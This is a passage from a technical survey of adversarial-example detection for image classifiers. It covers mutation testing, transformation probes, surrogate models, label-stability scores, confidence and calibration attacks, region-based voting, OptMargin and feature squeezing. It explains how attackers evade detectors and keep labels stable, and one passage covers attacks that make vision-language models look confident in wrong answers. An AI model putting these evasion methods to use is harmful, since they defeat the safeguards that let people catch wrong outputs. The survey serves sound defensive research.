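A largely overlapping group kept the input fixed and altered the classifier. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) made hundreds of slightly damaged copies of a network, called mutants. They then measured the label change rate, which is the share of mutants that gave the input a different label from the original network. They reasoned that the damage shifts the network's decision boundaries a little, so an image just past a boundary is likely to end up on the other side.

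The mutated copies of the network were made in four ways: replacing some weights with random values, shuffling the weights of some neurons, swapping neurons within a layer, and reversing the sign of some neurons' weights. Only mutants with at least 90% of the original network's accuracy were kept. Sign reversal caught the most attacks. On CIFAR-10, it was applied to 0.5% of the network's 7,914 neurons, or about 40. The predicted label then changed, on average, 5.05% of the time for clean images, 27.87% for FGSM, 33.95% for Carlini–Wagner and 47.70% for DeepFool.

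Wang and colleagues used the same kind of sequential test to decide how many mutants to run. With sign reversal, the detector caught 96.4% of attacks and other misclassified images on MNIST, using 74 mutants on average, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, using 86. But it also flagged 10.3% of clean MNIST images and 26% of clean CIFAR-10 images. These rates are high because the threshold was only just above the average label change rate of clean images, and many clean images exceed that average. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

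It isn't clear that altering the classifier detects adversarial examples better than altering the input. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 against Carlini–Wagner attacks for sign reversal, which alters the classifier, and 0.84 for counting label changes on altered inputs. Against FGSM, sign reversal scores slightly lower than counting label changes, at 0.90 compared with 0.91. Wang and colleagues appear to have taken the figures for altered inputs from earlier work, so the two sets of results may come from different networks.

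The method also needs much more preparation. Running a CIFAR-10 image through a mutant took less than a millisecond, but making one mutant by sign reversal and checking its accuracy took about 16 seconds. The timing analysis used an average of 69 mutants, and making that many for each new image would take over 18 minutes, so in practice a defender would have to make the mutants beforehand and store them.

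### Rotations, shifts and combined probes

A label count discards most of the information in the classifier's output. A copy whose "dog" confidence falls from 99% to 51% counts the same as one whose confidence stays at 99%. Some detectors therefore keep the full output for every copy and train a small neural network to recognise the patterns that attacks produce.

Tian, Yang and Cai (2018) used shifts and rotations in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*. They left the picture in place or moved it one or two pixels up, down, left or right, which gives nine positions. They then rotated each version by each of five angles, between −30° and 30° for MNIST and between −50° and 50° for CIFAR-10. This produced 45 versions, including the unaltered picture. The detector received ten logits for each version, or 450 numbers per image.

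A rotation of 50° can easily change the label of a clean picture, which would be a problem for a detector that only counts label changes. A trained detector can learn how clean pictures usually respond to each rotation and look for different responses, but it needs attacked images for training. Tian and colleagues made theirs with the Carlini–Wagner attack, using confidence settings κ of 0, 20 and 40. A detector trained only on κ = 0 did not generalise well to more confident attacks, while one trained on all three settings did best overall.

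The detector identified nearly 99% of oblivious Carlini–Wagner attacks. It also caught at least 96.7% of attacks by FGSM and its iterative version, which it had not seen in training. For the test, Tian and colleagues removed clean images that the classifier had mislabelled. These images tend to have unstable labels, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms in real use.

The 99% figure doesn't apply to an attacker who knows about the detector, although a later review, *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), describes it as a white-box result. When Tian and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the classifier and detector together, the detector caught almost nothing. They then varied each rotation by a random amount of up to 5°, which raised detection of these attacks to around 70%.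 Detection fell to zero when the attacker knew the exact angles. The experiment doesn't rule out that an attack designed to work across many random angles could evade the detector.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of probe matters. They used Inception V3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and three oblivious attacks: Carlini–Wagner, FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is similar to PGD but starts from the original image. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities before and after each probe, and flagged the image if the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives the share of images flagged with some of the probes.

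| Probe | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | BIM | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce colour depth to 4 bits | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |
| Enlarge by 10% and restore size | 100% | 73% | 13% | 13% |
| Mirror left to right | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Rotate by −10° | 96% | 74% | 58% | 10% |
| Replace each pixel with the brightest in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood | 96% | 71% | 88% | 21% |

Every probe in the table caught nearly all the Carlini–Wagner attacks, but Liu and colleagues also tested Poisson noise, which caught none. BIM keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and most probes missed most of its images. Reducing the colour depth flagged clean images more often than BIM images. A probe that catches nearly all minimum-size attacks can therefore be useless against an attack that uses its whole perturbation budget.

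Liu and colleagues combined nine probes in a detector called AdvJudge, which feeds the divergence from each into a small neural network. It reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single probe. It caught 94% of attacks, and 92% of its alarms were for actual attacks. Half of the test images were attacked, so these figures imply a false positive rate of about 8%. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

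AdvJudge was also trained on the same three attacks used to test it. It learned to treat a strong response to added noise as a sign of a clean image, perhaps because noise affected clean and FGSM images about equally. This rule may not hold for other attacks. An analysis of the network showed that it missed one Carlini–Wagner image mainly because the noise probe had produced a large divergence of 2.9. A simple threshold on the noise probe would have caught that image.

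### Comparing the label with another model's

Another way to test a label is to compare it with a second model's prediction. An attack on the first classifier may not fool the second, or may push it towards a different wrong class. *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, by He, Yang and colleagues, describes BEYOND, a detector that combines a second model with altered copies of the input. BEYOND makes 50 of these copies, called neighbours, and gives them to a network trained by self-supervised learning. This training uses no labels and teaches the network to produce similar internal features for different versions of the same picture. A small classification layer, trained afterwards, turns the features into labels.

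BEYOND counts how many of the copies' 50 labels match the original classifier's label for the unaltered input. It also counts how many copies have internal features close to those of the input, and it raises an alarm if either count is too low. The first count is a label-flip check in which one model labels the input and another labels the copies. The second uses more than the model's output. He and colleagues set both thresholds on clean images for a false positive rate of 5%, so the detector needs no attacked images for training.

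With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, BEYOND caught 82.8% of oblivious PGD attacks and 91.5% of Carlini–Wagner attacks. On ImageNet it caught 89.8% of PGD attacks but only 61.1% of FGSM attacks. The second model was less accurate on ImageNet, at 68.3% against 80.9% for the classifier, so the two must disagree on at least 12.6% of clean ImageNet pictures. A detector with a 5% false positive rate must leave many of these pictures unflagged, which may help some attacks pass. He and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows about BEYOND can evade it with a large enough perturbation.

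The second model can be much simpler. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) trained older kinds of classifier, such as decision trees, logistic regression and support vector machines, as surrogates that imitate a neural network's predictions. The simplest version of their detector flags an input whenever the surrogate and the network give different labels. It needs no altered copies of the input and adds little computation to the network's single forward pass.

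This version has no threshold, so its false positive rate is fixed at the share of clean images for which the two models predict different labels. Feldsar and colleagues therefore also tried a version that adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. The sum is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if each model gives 100% to a different class. Suppose the network gives dog, cat and fox 98%, 1% and 1%, and the surrogate gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. Both models predict "dog", so the label version accepts the input. But the differences add up to 0.96, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag it. A third version flags the input if the surrogate's confidence is low. For the two versions with thresholds, Feldsar and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 5% of clean training images.

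A surrogate must match the network's predictions on clean images and differ from them on attacked ones, and these aims conflict. Feldsar and colleagues trained surrogates on raw pixels, on a summary of the edges in each picture, and on the network's own internal features. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the check that compares labels worked best with raw pixels. Some surrogates did notably worse with the network's features, perhaps because an attack on the network also distorts them. On the more varied pictures of CIFAR-10, surrogates trained on pixels or edges were too inaccurate, so the researchers could use only the network's features.

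### A controlled comparison with confidence

Most of these studies compare label changes with other detectors, but they don't test whether the extra forward passes provide more information than the confidence of the original prediction. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild probes: a 2° rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Including the original image, this took seven forward passes, from which they computed three scores.

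- Label stability is the share of the six copies that keep the original label.
- Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the highest class probability.
- The combined score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation.

Suppose a model labels a picture "dog" with 90% confidence. Of six copies, five stay "dog", with confidences of 88%, 91%, 86%, 90% and 80%, and the sixth becomes "cat" with 60%. Label stability is 5/6, or 0.83. The changes in confidence average 0.08, so the combined score is 0.88. Low scores are suspicious. Confidence deviation ignores which class has the highest probability, so a copy that changed to "cat" with 90% confidence would add nothing to it, but would still lower label stability.

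On clean images, the scores were worse than confidence at separating correct from incorrect predictions. Kalita and Singh first tested networks pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the final layer for each dataset. For the convolutional networks, the average AUROC was 0.876 for confidence, 0.819 for the combined score and 0.700 for label stability alone. The 95% interval for the gap between confidence and the combined score was 0.043 to 0.073. Confidence also did better for vision transformers, at 0.891 against 0.855 for the combined score. The seven passes made prediction 8 to 15 times slower, depending on the network.

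When Kalita and Singh raised the strength of all six probes in steps on networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, the combined score's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.755. Wrong predictions can also be stable. On a set of retinal scans, one of the networks kept its label on 91% of the altered copies but was right about only 63% of the images, partly because some diseases were much rarer in the training data than in the test data, so the network consistently chose the common classes.

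Kalita and Singh also computed the new scores in the oblivious PGD experiment from the previous section, and the order was reversed under attack. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones at the same three budgets and repeats the confidence figures for comparison.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
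| Combined score, six probes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Combined score, noise probe only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The combined score beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before running the experiment. This is stronger evidence for label comparisons than a result on minimum-size attacks, because PGD images are often far past the boundary. Still, an AUROC of 0.829 means the score ranks about one in six pairs of attacked and clean images in the wrong order. The noise probe alone was worse than guessing at the two larger budgets. The best score in the table measures how far the probes move the network's internal features, so it needs more access to the network than a detector that sees only the output.

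### When a comparison adds information

Kalita and Singh explain both results with what they call a redundancy condition. Consider all the images to which a classifier gives the same logits, for example 4.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 1.0 for fox. The classifier labels them all cat, but some are not cats. Since the logits are identical, they can't separate the right predictions from the wrong ones. A probe can help only if the right and wrong predictions respond to it differently.

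Suppose half of these predictions are wrong. If a blur changes the label for 30% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then half of the images whose label changes are still wrong. If it changes the label for 10% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, then 86% of the images whose label changes are wrong, so the label change adds information about which predictions are wrong. Kalita and Singh prove the general result that if the movement of the logits under the probes is independent of correctness once the original logits are known, then no score that includes label stability and confidence deviation can beat the best score based on the original logits alone.

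They checked whether this roughly holds for clean images by sorting them into ten groups with similar margins. Within a group, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515, and label stability reached 0.535. The probes moved correctly and incorrectly classified images by similar amounts, so whether the label changed depended mostly on the margin, which was already available from the classifier's first pass. Six copies give only a rough estimate of that margin, which is probably why label stability did worse than confidence rather than matching it.

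Simplifying an image can help separate attacked images from clean ones. A PGD attack might give a cat picture logits of 1, 7 and 1, the same as those of a clear photograph of a dog. But the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on one exact set of pixel values. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels and JPEG compression discards fine detail, so both can weaken the perturbation while leaving larger shapes mostly intact. The attacked picture's logits may then move back towards "cat", while those of the real dog hardly change. Feature squeezing uses this effect to detect attacks by comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image.

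Ordinary noise can create a similar difference. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the classifiers were overconfident, and a score based on the blur probe alone separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Adding the stability scores to a confidence-based model raised its AUROC by about 0.13 when the model was trained on labelled examples of the same noise, but by only 0.009 when it was trained on clean images.

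An attacker can also try to remove the difference in stability between clean and attacked images. When Kalita and Singh included the probes in their attack's objective and gave stability enough weight, the attacked images became more stable than clean ones, but few of those attacks still changed the classifier's label.

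## How attackers keep the label from changing

An attacker who only wants to change the classifier's confidence can get past a label-flip check by keeping the perturbation too small to change the label. An attacker who wants a wrong label needs a larger perturbation, one that moves the input far enough past the decision boundary that the defender's probes don't bring the old label back.

### How far the logits must move to change a label

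Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that covers both cases. Suppose the classifier gives an input the label a with margin γ. Something then alters the input, and Δ is the list of resulting changes in the logits. If the label changes, then

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

The proof takes a few lines. Call the new label b. Before the change, a's logit was ahead of b's by at least γ, since γ is a's lead over its closest rival. Afterwards, b's logit is at least as high as a's, so b has gained at least γ on a:

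γ ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ |Δ_a| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

The third step holds because (s + t)² is at most 2(s² + t²), and the last holds because including the other classes cannot reduce the length of Δ.

A label check therefore finds no change whenever the margin exceeds √2 times the movement of the logits. The clean cat picture from the first section has a margin of 1.0, so its logits must move by at least 0.71 before its label can change. For the minimum-size attack, with a margin of 0.1, a movement of 0.07 can be enough. The PGD image, with a margin of 6, needs a movement of at least 4.24. The factor √2 can't be made smaller in general, because lowering the clean picture's cat logit by 0.5 and raising its dog logit by 0.5 moves the logits by 0.71 and produces a tie.

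A large movement in the logits doesn't necessarily change the label, because a rival class's logit has to rise relative to the current class's. For example, adding 10 to all three logits moves them a Euclidean distance of 17.3 but leaves every probability the same.

The attacker can keep the movement below the limit when the defender compares the received input with a reference, because the attacker's own perturbation causes that movement. If the defender compares the input with probed copies, the probe causes the movement, so the attacker has to raise the margin instead.

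### Changing the confidence but not the label

Suppose a classifier with two classes labels a stored reference "cat" with 99% confidence and labels the received file "cat" with 55%. The logit margin has fallen 96%, from 4.60 to 0.20, but a check that compares only the labels finds no difference.

If a classifier correctly labels a picture "cat" and still does so after an attacker alters it, the altered picture doesn't meet the usual definition of an adversarial example, because it isn't misclassified. An attacker who wanted the label "dog" has failed. An experiment that counts such pictures as evading a label check is counting failed attacks, unless something else in the system acts on the confidence.

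Many systems act on a prediction's confidence. In selective prediction, the system accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person, so lowering a correct prediction's confidence from 99% to 55% could send it for review. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of a company that lends to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. Suppose the model labels three applicants "will repay" with confidences of 92%, 88% and 61%, the company has money for two loans, and the third applicant will in fact default. An attacker who raises the 61% to 93% gets the third applicant a loan in place of the second. No label changes, so the model's accuracy stays the same, and a company that monitored only accuracy would not detect the attack.

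Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE, lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones. To do this, it takes one step based on the sign of the gradient of the confidence. If the step changes the label, the attacker halves the step size and tries again from the original image, leaving the image unchanged after 15 failures. The attack needs smaller perturbations than an ordinary one because it doesn't have to reach the decision boundary. It can also succeed partially, since giving a single wrong prediction higher confidence than a single correct one damages the ranking of predictions by confidence.

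The table gives results for EfficientNet-B0, an ImageNet classifier that was 77.67% accurate in every row. The last column is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds. In the rows marked "labels only", the attacker computed the perturbations on ten other networks and used the target only to check its labels.

| Attacker's access | Largest step per pixel | Average error among accepted predictions |
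|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 6.9% |
| Full | 0.0005 | 29.2% |
| Full | 0.005 | 55.3% |
| Labels only | 0.0005 | 7.9% |
| Labels only | 0.005 | 18.5% |
| Labels only | 0.05 | 30.1% |

When the attacker had full access to the model and used a step of 0.005, almost all the predictions would have been wrong for an operator who accepted only the most confident fifth. The average step after halving was 0.0026. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart on the same 0-to-1 scale, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round some of these changes away.

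ACE also worked on confidence scores that take more computation. Averaging the predictions of several networks made the score more resilient but didn't protect it. The attack raised the error rate of SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate output trained to decide which predictions to reject, from 0.67% to 8.29% on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted. The main practical obstacle for the attacker is knowing which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could use another accurate model's predictions instead of the true labels. They also point out that some attackers wouldn't care which predictions are correct, such as one who wants every "approve" to look certain and every "reject" to look doubtful.

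### Attacks on calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tests four ways of making a classifier poorly calibrated without changing any labels. The attacks accept a change to the image only if it moves the confidence in the desired direction and leaves the label unchanged. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The attacker saw only the network's output. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

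| Attack | Aim | Average confidence | Calibration error | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.6% | 0.05 | |
| Underconfidence | Bring the top two classes level | 46.5% | 0.54 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | Raise the predicted class to 100% | 99.6% | 0.12 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lower correct predictions, raise wrong ones | 50.2% | 0.61 | 73 |
| Random confidence | Give each image a random confidence | 51.4% | 0.56 | 69 |

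Overconfidence does little harm to calibration here because most of the predictions are right. In theory, maximum miscalibration could do much more harm. With accuracy q and K classes, the worst case gives every wrong prediction a confidence of 100% and every correct one a confidence of 1/K. The calibration error is then (1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K, or 0.99 for this network. The attack falls short of this, which Obadinma and colleagues attribute to the limited number of attack steps. Their objective probably contributes too, because it stops lowering confidence once the top two classes tie, when each can still have nearly half the probability instead of a hundredth.

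Lowering confidence also takes fewer queries than raising it. For images that started at about 90%, lowering the confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it to about 99% took 36.5. This may be because raising it requires a larger change in the logits. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% changes the margin between the logits by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4.

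Obadinma and colleagues then tried three published detectors that examine the image or the network's internal activity. On CIFAR-100, the best of them against calibration attacks had an AUROC of 0.998 against the ordinary version of the black-box attack, but 0.902 against the underconfidence version and 0.781 against the overconfidence version. But on traffic signs, with an attack that used the network's gradients, one detector still reached 0.948 and 0.990 against these two versions.

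None of these detectors checks whether an image's label changes under a probe such as mild noise. Such a check might catch some underconfidence attacks that a comparison with a reference would miss, because the attacked image keeps its label but lies close to the decision boundary, where the noise may change it. Overconfidence attacks instead move the image away from the boundary, which should make its label more stable.

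More recent work extends these attacks beyond image classifiers. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), the attacker alters a graph to change a graph neural network's confidence but not its label. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that write free-text answers to questions about pictures. They required every character of the answer to stay the same after saving the altered picture as an 8-bit image. They tested four models on three sets of questions, using seven confidence scores based on the models' output probabilities or internal activity.

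On clean pictures, the median score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the model and question set. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack reduced this to 0.09 or lower in every case, so the models looked most confident where they were wrong. This attack requires knowing which answers are right. When the attacker instead guessed this from the model's original confidence, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46 on the two scores that allowed a fair test, which is still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. This second result is a better guide to most real attacks.

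In the worst case, a system accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. Its threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures. Comparing the models' full output probabilities might not expose the attack either. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues forced the probabilities for every word of the answer to stay close to the original ones, 62% of the effect remained.

### Crossing the boundary and staying across it

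An attacker who wants a wrong label has to think about the defender's probes. Suppose the received picture lies at an L2 distance d past a flat decision boundary, and the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the picture back. In a small colour image with 3,072 values and a σ of 0.05, the noise as a whole has a length of about 2.8, but its component in any one direction is typically only about 0.05. That component has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are, so each noisy copy crosses back with probability

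Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. With m independent copies, the chance of at least one changed label is 1 − (1 − Φ(−d/σ))ᵐ. Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, use this calculation to estimate how large a perturbation their detector can notice. The table gives the values for σ = 0.05.

| Distance past the boundary | Chance that one copy changes label | Chance of at least one change in 50 copies |
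|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34% | Almost 100% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% | 68% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% | 0.16% |

Shrinking the perturbation would therefore make this attack easier to detect. The check almost always catches a picture just past the boundary, but almost never catches one ten times as far past it. The defender can't avoid the problem by raising the threshold, since requiring two changed labels in 50 would cut detection at a distance of 0.10 from 68% to 32%.

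The same formula applies to clean pictures. A clean picture that lies 0.10 from a flat boundary also has a 68% chance of at least one changed label, which would cause a false alarm in a detector that requires only one. Stronger noise doesn't help to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. Doubling σ to 0.10 raises the chance of a change at a distance of 0.20 from 0.003% to 2.3% per copy for both. In this model, the check works only if clean pictures tend to lie further from the boundary than attacked ones.

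### Voting over a small region

If the boundary were flat, each noisy copy would more likely than not keep the wrong label, because the probability of losing it, Φ(−d/σ), is below one half for any positive d. A majority vote over the copies would then usually return the attacker's label. In practice, such votes often restore the correct label.

Cao and Gong (2017) first observed this on a handwritten zero in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. They used Carlini–Wagner attacks to make a classifier label it as each of the other nine digits, then drew 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each attacked image. For most of these images, the classifier labelled the majority of the points "0". This suggests that the wrong label occupied only a narrow region, which random noise leaves in most directions. *Decision Boundary Analysis of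 Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) later measured the distance to the boundary in many random directions and found the same pattern around low-confidence Carlini–Wagner images. The flat-boundary formula can therefore underestimate how often noise changes the label of a minimum-size attack.

Cao and Gong used the observation to build a defence called region-based classification. It draws 1,000 random points from a hypercube around the input, labels each with the ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label. A defender could also use these points to detect adversarial examples, by flagging inputs whose ordinary label differs from the most common one. Cao and Gong chose to correct the label instead because flagged inputs would probably need human review, which a self-driving car can't wait for.

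The important setting is r, the largest change a point may make to any pixel. If r is too small, the points stay inside the pocket, and if it is too large, clean images start to get wrong labels. Cao and Gong increased r in steps of 0.01 and kept the largest value at which accuracy on clean validation images was no lower than the ordinary classifier's. This gave 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean test images did not fall for either. The table shows how often oblivious targeted attacks succeeded. The JSMA attack changes a few pixels by large amounts.

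| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 29% |
| FGSM | 38% | 11% | 72% | 50% |
| JSMA | 100% | 53% | 100% | 78% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack that finds the smallest perturbations does worst against the vote. FGSM is cruder and often overshoots the decision boundary, so more of its adversarial examples are still misclassified under the vote. When any wrong label counted as a success, FGSM still succeeded on every image.

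An attacker can also make Carlini–Wagner attacks overshoot by raising the confidence setting κ. Cao and Gong report that a high enough κ defeated the vote every time, but added 70% more noise on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10. Those figures come from using the same κ for every image, which adds more noise than the easy ones need. When the attacker tried several values and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image, the average L2 size rose by only about 32% on MNIST (from 2.01 to 2.65) and 44% on CIFAR-10 (from 0.18 to 0.26). Some of the high-κ digits looked like different digits, though, so the attack's true success rate was below 100%.

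Cao and Gong also tried an attack designed for the vote, which extends a finished adversarial example's perturbation in the same direction. Even with the perturbation doubled, it succeeded on at most 64% of MNIST attempts. That direction leads to the nearest patch of the wrong label, but the wrong label may not fill the whole neighbourhood there.

### Searching for a neighbourhood with the wrong label

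He, Li and Song made the neighbourhood part of the search. Their attack, OptMargin, takes the Carlini–Wagner objective and applies its loss to 20 shifted copies of the image at once:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′ + v₁) + … + ℓ(x′ + v₂₀))

Here each ℓ is the true class's lead over its closest rival, cut off at zero. The shifts v₁ to v₁₉ have random directions, at right angles to one another, and equal lengths. The last shift, v₂₀, is zero, so that the classifier also mislabels the image itself. The attacker draws the shifts once and keeps them fixed, because changing them at every step would make the optimisation unstable.

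A high κ gives the wrong label a large lead at a single point, but that lead may not survive noise. OptMargin instead makes the wrong label lead at 20 points spread around the image, even if only narrowly. He, Li and Song tested it on 100 images from each dataset against a vote over 100 random points, using Cao and Gong's values of r. The table gives perturbation size as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

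| Images | MNIST, size | MNIST, vote correct | CIFAR-10, size | CIFAR-10, vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |

The vote corrected most of the low-confidence Carlini–Wagner images but almost none of the OptMargin ones. When set to produce very high confidence (κ = 40), the Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations of 0.214 and 2.86, much larger than OptMargin's. OptMargin's changes were still visible on the digits, but a person could easily recognise the original number.

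Although the defender used fresh random points unknown to the attacker, 20 fixed directions were enough for the attacker to make the wrong label stable under that noise. The attacker evaluated only 20 copies per step, while the defender needed 100 for every input, but the slowest attacks still took about eight minutes per image on a 2016 graphics card.

OptMargin images were still less robust to random noise than clean images, because the attack protects the label only within a small neighbourhood of the image. To look further out, He, Li and Song moved away from each image in about 1,000 random directions and recorded how far away the label changed and what it changed to. On MNIST, no simple threshold on the smallest or median distance accurately separated clean from OptMargin images. A small neural network given all the distances did better, missing 7.2% of OptMargin images and flagging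 9.6% of clean ones. But it needed OptMargin images for training. When trained only on low-confidence Carlini–Wagner images, the same network missed 74.1% of OptMargin images.

This detector still uses only predicted labels, so it shows that label changes can provide more information than a vote in a small region does. It is slow, taking up to about 70 seconds per image, and He, Li and Song left open whether an attacker could also imitate the distances.

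### What stability costs the attacker

In the flat-boundary model, we can calculate how large a perturbation must be to keep the label stable under noise. Suppose a clean picture lies 0.15 from the boundary and the defender checks 50 noisy copies with σ = 0.05. A perturbation of 0.17 changes the label, but noise will almost certainly flip it back in at least one copy. At 0.25, the chance of at least one flip is 68%, and at 0.35 it is 0.16%. The attacker therefore has to roughly double the perturbation to go from near-certain detection to almost none.

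The extra perturbation matters only to an attacker whose perturbation limit is barely large enough to cross the boundary. On Cao and Gong's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the best of three untargeted L-infinity attacks fooled the classifier on every image with an average perturbation of 0.005, and fooled the vote on every image with 0.007. The usual test limit of 8/255, or 0.031, is more than four times the larger figure.

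Adversarial training makes attackers use larger perturbations to cross the decision boundary, but getting a label that stays stable doesn't necessarily take much more. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average perturbation that the low-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack needed from 0.82 to 3.83. OptMargin needed 4.08 on the same network, 7% more, and the vote labelled 5% of the resulting images correctly.

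## Measuring changes in confidence, absolute and relative

A label-flip check misses any change in confidence that leaves the label the same. A detector that compares probabilities can catch these changes. It needs the same forward passes as a label check, plus access to the classifier's confidence. Its designer must also choose how to measure the change, and that choice can change which of two inputs looks more suspicious.

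### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) start from the idea that pictures contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Their detector removes some of the detail and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. They call each simplifying step a squeezer and use three kinds.

- Colour depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. For b bits, it multiplies the value (between 0 and 1) by 2ᵇ − 1, rounds the result and divides by 2ᵇ − 1 again.
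- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels but mostly keeps edges.
- Non-local smoothing finds similar patches elsewhere in the picture and averages them.

At 3 bits, pixel values of 0.40 and 0.42 both become 3/7, so rounding erases the difference. But 0.35 becomes 2/7 and 0.36 becomes 3/7, so rounding can also enlarge a small change. Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels by large amounts, and median smoothing works better against those.

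The detector runs the classifier on the original picture x and on each squeezed copy xₖ. If g is the vector of softmax probabilities, the suspicion score is

score(x) = maxₖ ‖g(x) − g(xₖ)‖₁

The L1 distance, which Feldsar and colleagues also used, is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, and it runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the classifier gives dog, cat and fox 98%, 1% and 1% on the original, 95%, 3% and 2% on a rounded copy, and 60%, 35% and 5% on a smoothed copy. The copies' distances from the original are 0.06 and 0.76, and the score is the larger of the two, 0.76. All three versions are labelled "dog", so a label check would not detect any change.

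Conversely, a label can change even when the score is low. If two classes go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the score is only 0.04.

Xu and colleagues use the largest distance because different squeezers undo different perturbations and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They acknowledge that this also selects the squeezer that most degrades a clean picture, which may raise the false positive rate.

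Classifying only the squeezed picture would be riskier than comparing its prediction with the original picture's. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The picture would look uniformly grey, but rounding to 1 bit would turn it into any black-and-white pattern the attacker chose. Comparing the two predictions would easily expose this trick.

### Detection rates and thresholds

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on successful oblivious attacks. The table shows the share of these attacks that the best combination of squeezers caught, and the average confidence of each attack's images on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner and JSMA rows cover attacks that targeted the next class in the list. DeepFool is missing for MNIST because its images were unrecognisable.

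| Attack | Caught, MNIST | Caught, CIFAR-10 | Confidence, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 84.9% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 95.3% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |
| JSMA | 100% | 83.7% | 43.3% |
| All attacks tested | 98.2% | 84.5% | |

The adversarial images in the Carlini–Wagner row had higher average confidence than clean ones (97.9% against 92.2%), so a threshold for low confidence would have missed most of them. Feature squeezing caught them all by comparing predictions before and after squeezing. The detection rates are rough because each attack had only 100 starting images and half of the examples were used to choose the threshold.

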